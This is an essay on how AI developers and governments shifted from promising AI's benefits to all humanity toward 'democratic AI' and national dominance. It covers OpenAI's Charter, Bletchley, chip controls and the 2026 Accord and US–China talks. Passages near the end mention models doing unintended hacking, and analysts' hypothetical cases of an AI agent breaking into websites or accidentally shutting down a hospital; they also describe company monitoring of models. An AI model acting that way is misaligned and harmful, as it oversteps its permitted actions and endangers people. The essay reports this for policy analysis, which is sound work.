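# From "all of humanity" to "democratic AI": how developers and governments changed the way they describe who AI is for

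## What did developers and governments promise humanity?

Between 2015 and 2023, the best-known public promises from developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and governments were that the technology would benefit everyone. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, began with the stated goal of benefiting humanity as a whole. In November 2023, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI should be safe "for the good of all". From 2024, company leaders and governments said more often that democracies, or the United States in particular, had to stay ahead of authoritarian states. OpenAI began using the term "democratic AI" for AI that people develop, use and deploy in ways that protect democratic principles.

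A public pledge that advanced AI will benefit everyone, whatever their country, does not obviously conflict with the newer language of "democratic AI". Someone could want democracies to build the strongest systems first because they expect democracies to share them. Whether the two are compatible depends on what the early pledges committed anyone to do. Read closely, those pledges committed to less than the phrase "all of humanity" suggests.

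### OpenAI's founding announcement

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company that aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. Its founders reasoned that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and that it could then do great good or great damage. They therefore wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest. OpenAI promised to share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions, and strongly encourage its staff to publish papers and code. Donors had committed $1 billion. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI repeated the goal and added that it wanted AI's benefits spread as widely and evenly as possible.

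In the announcement, the founders also wrote that AI should extend each individual's will and, "in the spirit of liberty", reach people as broadly and evenly "as possible". The line now ends there on OpenAI's website, but the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* reads "as is possible safely". The quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same ending. The loss of "safely" matters a little, because the word gave OpenAI a reason to hold technology back.

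An outside critic wrote to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair with Sam Altman, that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in January 2016 that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". His email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages made public largely through Musk's later court case against Altman.

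So benefiting from AI and having access to it became separate questions early on. The same disagreement now applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the learned numbers on which a model's behaviour depends) so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Publication is hard to undo. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. A week later the weights leaked and anyone could download them.

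### Who benefits, who builds first, who decides

In June 2015, six months before the announcement, Altman emailed Musk a plan for the project. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that required, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In May, Altman had given his reason for starting the project. He thought nobody could stop AI from being developed, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

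Under the plan, the world would benefit, someone other than Google would build AI first, and five people, all of them rich and none of them elected, would decide what counts as a benefit and on what terms people receive it. The phrase "for the good of the world" specifies only who should benefit. The same phrase could be used if the United States Congress, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party or the United Nations made those decisions instead.

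This draft was only a proposal, and by November Altman was proposing a different board, made up of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. But the public announcement a few weeks later included no procedure for the rest of humanity to influence what the company did on its behalf.

Seger and colleagues found that people who call for "democratising AI" may mean wider use of it, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of the profits, or wider control over decisions about it. These goals can conflict, as when a public votes to restrict a dangerous system and so gains control over AI but loses some access to it. People can benefit from AI without using it themselves. An AI tool for drug discovery can also help someone design toxins, so a society might let only a few laboratories use it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Who builds AI first is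 a separate question, because whoever is early enough can set terms for the others, however many people take part later.

### The Charter of 2018

Between the announcement and the Charter, the founders changed their view of what AI would cost as they came to think that progress depended on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. In July 2017 emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and guessed that human-level AI might take less than $10 billion of hardware.

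The same month, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling this perhaps another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, agreed and proposed a non-profit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit that also made hardware, then a "Government project" at a date he marked with question marks. National rivalry was already part of the founders' private reasoning in 2017. Governments have since acted on a related worry through export controls, which limit the sale of chips, chip-making tools or AI models to foreign buyers.

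OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, sets out the principles behind its work. It opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome.

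OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The commitment makes no exception for friendly governments. But it does not define "unduly", so a reader who thinks a temporary American lead is the safest arrangement available could argue that such a lead would not concentrate power unduly.

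OpenAI's Charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another party's interests before their own, as a trustee does for the beneficiary of a trust. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and promised to act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. A beneficiary can normally sue a trustee who breaches this duty, but the Charter gives members of the public no equivalent way to hold OpenAI to its promise. Whether OpenAI has kept to the duty is now disputed.

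The most unusual promise, made under the heading of long-term safety, was that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

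The conditions do not mention nationality, so on a literal reading, a Chinese laboratory that met them would qualify, as would a project run by the American government. But the project must be "value-aligned", and anyone who believes that no project under an authoritarian government can have the right values will read the clause as a promise to assist only projects in democracies. The Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a project is value-aligned.

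**Technical leadership.** OpenAI argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, so it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities itself. This is in tension with the promise to stop and assist, since a company that must lead has an ongoing incentive to judge that its rivals fall short on values or safety. Together, the two clauses partly answer the question of who should build first. OpenAI will try to, but will yield to a safe project that is closer to success.

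OpenAI promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to help create a global community to address the problems AGI would raise. It still published most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this over time, while sharing safety, policy and standards research became more important. Its founders had offered a broader openness in 2015.

The text mentions no country, political system or method of distribution, although one such method existed in outline by the time Seger and colleagues wrote. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, an AI company would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of the world's economic output, for instance 1 per cent. A distributor would then use the money to fund projects that raise welfare. Someone could check whether a company had followed that rule,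 whereas people who sincerely share the aim of "the benefit of all" can still disagree about who gets what.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI hoped for a global conversation about how to govern AGI and how to share its benefits and access to it fairly. OpenAI also warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, as a misaligned AI could. It did not say that a democracy should therefore develop superintelligence first.

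The last of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed, holds that superintelligence should serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization". This explicitly rules out a purely national benefit, but it would allow a single state to build the system if everyone gained. A commentator whom the Future of Life Institute quoted on the principle explained why it was useful to state it early. He or she drew on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair outcome is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which country or firm would lead, so nobody yet had a strong selfish interest in breaking the principle. The same argument implies that a pledge from that period is weak evidence of what its makers would do once they were ahead.

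### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments made their own promise in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government (2023) presented the result as a world-first agreement among leading AI nations. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the parties to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI safely and "for the good of all", and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The text refers to human rights but does not contain the word "democracy".

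The countries' main concern was frontier AI. They defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models, along with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. Under this definition, a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. The countries believed such systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not, and that many of the risks were inherently international and best addressed through cooperation.

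The countries then agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own risk-based policies, collaborating "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. The agreement set no limits on what they could build and no penalty for a country that did nothing.

According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present welcomed a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but only "a number of countries", together with the companies developing frontier AI, agreed that states should test new models before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is a later edition of the scientific report, with an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the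 OECD and the European Union each nominated a member.

The Bletchley summit made less progress on distributing AI's benefits. The UK Government listed equity, or how the broadest range of people could benefit from AI, among the more ambitious questions that participants would return to at later summits, first in South Korea and then in France. The most concrete offer at Bletchley was an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners.

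The declaration states who should benefit from AI and leaves most decisions to each national government. It does not address who should build AI first, so Washington and Beijing could both accept all of it and keep trying to outpace other countries.

OpenAI made both kinds of claim in a December 2024 post about its dispute with Musk. It said it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", and in the next sentence restated its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the wording of that mission sixteen months later. OpenAI offered no argument for how U.S. leadership in building AI would lead to benefits for all of humanity.

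## How did governments come to treat AI as a national contest?

Governments described AI as a contest between nations years before AI companies did so in public. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made the best-known early remark on 1 September 2017, in an online lesson for Russian schools. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected audience at more than a million children. Putin told them that AI was the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", and that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017).

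Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how, according to AP's *Putin* (2017). His line about ruling the world became famous without these remarks, but read alongside them it is as much a warning about concentrated power as a call to win. He probably gave up little by making the offer, since a country that expects to trail has more reason than the leader to object to a monopoly.

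Six weeks earlier, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had published a plan to seize a "major strategic opportunity" in AI (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017) and build a "first-mover advantage" (another English version, China's State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, 2017). According to China Justice Observer's summary (2017), China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make significant breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. The news article that Musk forwarded to his OpenAI co-founders that July was about this plan.

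China's State Council expected AI to drive economic growth, strengthen national defence and help the authorities maintain social stability. The country's leaders also kept using universal language. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system.

In February 2019, during his first term, Donald Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI. He justified it on grounds of economic and national security, and as a chance to shape AI around American values. So the national framing that became prominent in 2025 had an American precedent, and the argument about democracies as a group came between the two.

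### The commission's case for democracies

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Technology executives helped to write the American government's case for treating AI as a national contest before the companies that later built the leading chatbots adopted that view.

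In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. They argued that an opponent whose sensors, weapons and analysts use AI can find targets and make decisions faster than people working alone, so a military without AI would be likely to lose to one that had it. They also feared that China's use of AI for surveillance and repression would spread to other countries, and they saw the competition as one between political values as well as economies.

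They wanted the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and they wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. They also wanted the government to organise allied countries into a coalition on emerging technology. Such a coalition would give the word "democracies" some practical meaning, because its members would coordinate their research, standards and export rules.

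The commissioners thought some agreements were possible despite the rivalry. They recommended that the United States declare publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision.

### The chip controls

Biden's government took up the commission's interest in chips but dropped its limit on how large a lead to seek. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For certain basic technologies, including advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The new goal gave the United States a reason to slow its rivals' progress, which it could tolerate under the old goal as long as it advanced too.

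Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and indicated that it would normally refuse them. It also restricted chip-making equipment and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. Officials said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the essential machinery, introduced their own controls in 2023.

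The Commerce Department defined a restricted chip by both how fast it could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that calculated quickly but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department removed the data-exchange test, which brought those versions under the controls, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

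Trump's second administration first tightened the controls, then loosened them. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25 per cent. Military concerns alone do not explain these terms, because taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to an army.

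### Three tiers of countries

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden issued an order asking officials to help ensure that AI "benefits the whole world". His national security memorandum of October 2024 was the clearest American attempt to combine wider benefits with a national lead. In it, he directed officials to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to work with a wide range of allies and partners to build international rules that would realise democratic values and promote "worldwide benefits from AI".

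The memorandum gives little argument for how American leadership would benefit the whole world. It could do so if the United States shared the technology or used its lead to win agreement on safety rules. But Biden did not specify how much the rest of the world should benefit.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 was more specific about access. A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department sorted the world into three tiers:

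- The United States and eighteen close allies, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, roughly 120 of them, faced a cap on large purchases. The standard allowance came to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country up to 2027, with ways for trusted companies and cooperative governments to obtain more.
- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy the chips.

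The middle tier included both democracies, such as India, Poland and Switzerland, and autocracies, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The department was sorting countries by how far it trusted them to keep chips from being diverted to China, and an elected government does not guarantee that a country will do so.

Companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad also had to accept limits on where they put their computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States, so even a close ally could not host most of it. The company could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

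Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The withdrawal ended the formal ranking, but those countries still had no right to the chips, and the United States would deal with them one by one.

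### "Dominance" and the refusal in Paris

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he made it American policy to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance" to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He also told his advisers to write an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (text reprinted by Counsel Stack).

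"Leadership" and "dominance" can describe the same ranking, but "leadership" implies that other countries can choose whether to follow, while "dominance" implies that their consent is unnecessary. Even so, Trump kept "human flourishing" and put it first, without limiting it to Americans.

Vice-President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and that the United States wanted to be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned the leaders against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of using AI for surveillance and propaganda, and criticised Europe's regulation of American technology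 companies.

Vance's speech therefore contains both kinds of contest. He presents authoritarian governments as the danger and America as the supplier of the alternative, while democratic allies appear mainly as customers and as regulators who might get in the way.

About sixty countries and international organisations, including China, India and France, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI "for People and the Planet". The United States and the United Kingdom refused, though both had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier. Neither document imposed legal duties on its signatories. The US government came closest to explaining its refusal in Vance's speech.

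### Was the change only American?

The British government, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, said that it agreed with much of the Paris statement but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Vance thought the discussion of risk had gone too far, while Britain wanted more attention to national security risks.

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute, which tests advanced models for the government, would focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would protect citizens of Britain and its allies from people who might use AI against "democratic values". He called keeping citizens safe the main job of any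 government.

Britain had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January, a week before Trump took office. This suggests that the new name was not simply an imitation of Washington, though it may well have been convenient in dealing with Trump. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the plan, wanted Britain to make AI rather than just take what others made, and to have national champions at the frontier. The government accepted the plan and tied it to economic growth.

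Britain's Labour government, which had no attachment to "America First", had also begun to describe AI in terms of national advantage. It still mentioned allies and democratic values, and it did not speak of dominance, which would have been implausible for a country of Britain's size. The shift towards national interest therefore extended beyond the United States, but replacing "democracies" with one country's name was more distinctively American.

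### The Action Plan and the reasons for a contest

In July 2025, Trump published the plan he had asked for under the title *Winning the Race*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure at home, and lead in international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, including one to promote exports of American AI. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* also describes these orders in terms of a global race.

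In the plan's introduction, Trump's advisers still included allies, writing that "the United States and its allies" had to win. But the plan's foreign policy offered American technology to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", and a country could join by buying from American suppliers, whether or not it held elections. The section on open-weight models called for models founded on "American values".

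The advisers also expected victory to bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". The January order had listed the same three purposes without "for the American people", a phrase that could apply only to security or to flourishing as well. When the White House summarised the order in November 2025, it kept "global AI dominance" and left out human flourishing.

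Officials in all these governments gave military risk as a reason, and it best fits the idea of a contest. Military strength is relative, so one side's better weapons make the other side less safe even if neither intends to attack. The economic reason fits less well. The Action Plan predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain the most, and profits and standards do depend partly on who comes first. But people in one country can also benefit from medicines or cheaper goods that another country's AI made possible, so one country's economic lead need not leave the others worse off.

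Elected governments also have a reason to put their own countries first, because they answer to voters at home. Kyle said this openly, and Vance implied it when he promised in Paris to put American workers at the centre of AI policy. Voters pay for their government and, unlike people abroad, can choose or remove it. A minister who spent public money on benefits for all of humanity would have to explain to them why it was worth it. This makes a national priority understandable, and even a duty on some views of democracy. But a government can also serve its voters by cooperating, so putting them first doesn't mean other countries have to lose. Accountability to voters also doesn't fully explain the contest, because China's leaders adopted the same goal without facing competitive national elections.

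### The Accord of September 2026

Trump's government continued to use similar language in 2026. In an order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump declared that the United States leads in AI because "we refuse to stifle this innovation". The order also promises an "America First cybersecurity effort" to increase "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). That month he sent the national security agencies a memorandum asking them to work more closely with AI companies and guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

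The June order also created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to their cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Some governments and companies had agreed to similar testing at Bletchley, but Trump justified the scheme as part of an American lead in AI.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess the same controls, and an independent committee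 of the company's board would oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His position on this had hardly changed since Paris.

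The Accord returned to universal language. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as wanting "a positive future for the American people and the world" and "a safe future for everyone". Trump signed an order the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its opening, as quoted by The Western Journal, celebrates American innovators and the technology's value in "empowering Americans". The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no law and puts no duty on private companies.

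The change in wording is easiest to see side by side.

| Text | Who should lead or act | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | The United States, working with other countries | "the whole world" |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | The United States, with "allies and partners" | "worldwide benefits" |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | "America's global AI dominance" | "human flourishing", with no country named |
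| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "the United States and its allies" | "human flourishing", with "the American people" named |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | "our global AI dominance" | American security and industry |
| The Accord, September 2026 | "every company" | "the American people and the world"; "everyone" |

Biden already wanted the United States to lead, so the largest change between 2024 and 2025 was that the rest of the world became less prominent (right-hand column). The Accord made it prominent again, but in a text about preventing accidents. Its four commitments could make people in Kenya or Brazil safer, because a model that hacks computers can do so across borders. They do not require any company to share profits, technology or decisions with those people.

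Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its purpose, as Crowell & Moring quote him, was to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

### Talks with Beijing

Four days before he signed the Accord, Trump ended a summit with Xi in Washington by agreeing to a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which the two governments would discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), presents the results under the heading "Delivering for Americans", which repeats the argument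 from voters, this time in support of cooperation.

The governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. American officials said both sides would use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected its choice of words, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he intended to keep that lead. Xi instead spoke of keeping the technology under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. By 2 October, Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

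The incident channel was a modest commitment, and it still needed much work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

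Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allowed. He thought the United States was ahead but China was near enough to believe it could catch up, so both had a reason to protect what they knew. That secrecy is also a reason to have the channel, because a government that knows little about its rival's systems could mistake an accident for an attack.

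In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while they continued to compete for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not autonomously carry out "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

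This military pledge would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is less firm than it sounds. The evidence for it is Bessent's account in a television interview. Chinese state media reported a broader call from Xi for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The word "major" is also open to interpretation, and neither government announced a way to check the other's weapons.

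Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. The exemption depends on a company's nationality, so Indonesian and Brazilian companies do not qualify, even though both countries hold competitive elections.

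In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips in China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

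## How did OpenAI and other developers take up "democratic AI"?

On 4 June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, one of the first detailed arguments from inside the industry for treating AI as a contest between political systems. Kannegieter (2024) described the manuscript as book-sized. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

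Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027. He thought AI systems would then speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He therefore thought a lead of a few months could decide the contest, and he believed China could still win it. In his view, American laboratories protected their work so badly that they were handing China their most important secrets. He concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought "no startup can handle superintelligence", and predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Brockman had suggested a similar idea in 2017.

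Aschenbrenner wanted a small group of democracies to develop superintelligence together. They would offer its peaceful benefits to a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, and all the countries in that wider group would agree not to build their own.

Kannegieter objected that the forecast of imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The case for a race depends on the same assumptions, because a lead of a few months matters little if progress is gradual. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

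*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection, that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous rivalry Aschenbrenner claimed only to describe. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove the gravest threats of the twentieth century because leaders had come to see them as problems of national defence, to be met with force and deterrence, rather than as dangers to all humanity.

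### Altman's choice between two futures

Sam Altman made a similar case to a much larger audience in a Washington Post op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, on 25 July 2024. He described two possible futures and said there was "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies develop AI, spread its benefits and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments or movements use AI to "cement and expand their power" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*).

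Altman thought the American lead in AI was real but insecure, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. If they succeeded, he expected them to force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he also predicted that they would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. This prediction connects his argument to the older pledge to benefit all of humanity, because helping democracies win would then help everyone.

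Altman's second future was not the only alternative to his first, because the choice he offered combines the question of who leads in AI with the question of whether the leader shares it. A democracy could lead and keep most of the benefits for its own citizens or companies. A company under an authoritarian government could also give its models away, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did six months later when it released its R1 model with open weights. That doesn't make the Chinese government generous, and a free model can still carry security risks or censorship.

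He then set out four steps for the United States and its companies.

- **Security.** Companies and the government would develop better defences for data centres, so that hackers could not steal model weights or training data. The aim was to keep the coalition ahead.
- **Infrastructure.** The country would build many more data centres and power plants. Altman compared them to the fibre-optic cables that had kept the United States at the centre of the internet economy, and called infrastructure "destiny".
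- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington would clarify its export controls and its rules on foreign investment. It would also decide which chips, training data and code companies could keep in data centres abroad and which were too sensitive to leave the country.
- **Global norms.** Governments would create new ways to agree on how to develop and deploy AI, with attention to safety and a role for the Global South.

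Altman suggested several models for the last step. He had previously proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He also suggested linking the national AI safety institutes, or copying the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's addresses. The US government set up ICANN in 1998 and kept formal oversight of it until 2016, so following that model could mean shared control from the start or a long period of American control first.

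Altman proposed that other countries could join the coalition, host data centres under American rules, and build on open models that the coalition made available. Those that agreed to follow "democratic AI protocols" could draw on an investment fund to expand their own computing capacity. He did not explain who would write the protocols. He also wrote that the United States would need to keep up a dialogue with China, which softens the either/or choice a little because it gives China a part in setting global norms as well as the role of opponent.

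In the interview with Axios, Altman said that "the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world" needed to win. His op-ed ended with the aim of benefiting "the most people possible", which sounds close to OpenAI's mission but is weaker. A plan can meet that aim and still leave out people its author believes it cannot reach.

### How OpenAI's wording hardened

In October 2024, on the day Biden issued his national security memorandum, OpenAI (2024) called support for American and allied work on AI "essential to our mission" of sharing the benefits widely. It wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. It also allowed for more national security work while keeping its ban on using its technology to harm people or develop weapons.

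On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, OpenAI published *AI in America*, an "Economic Blueprint" for American policymakers. In the foreword, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". A few pages later, OpenAI called AI "a race America can and must win". It warned that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects and would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it.

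The Blueprint also explained what OpenAI meant by "democratic AI". Rules for AI should follow values that, in its account, the United States had always stood for:

- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, if they follow common-sense safety standards;
- preventing governments from using AI to gain power over their citizens or to coerce other states.

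Only the last of these separates a democracy from an autocracy with a market economy. None mentions voting or gives the public a say in what AI companies do.

OpenAI argued that American leadership would help everyone else too. It expected more American-led development to make AI more widely deployed and more trusted, so that more people would benefit, and it called this a "flywheel". OpenAI offered little evidence for any of these predictions. The link between American leadership and wide deployment seems the weakest, since people also choose a model for its price and for what they are allowed to do with it. In the same document, OpenAI asked the government to limit exports of the most advanced models to adversary nations. People in those countries would therefore benefit only indirectly, for instance from a medicine discovered elsewhere with AI.

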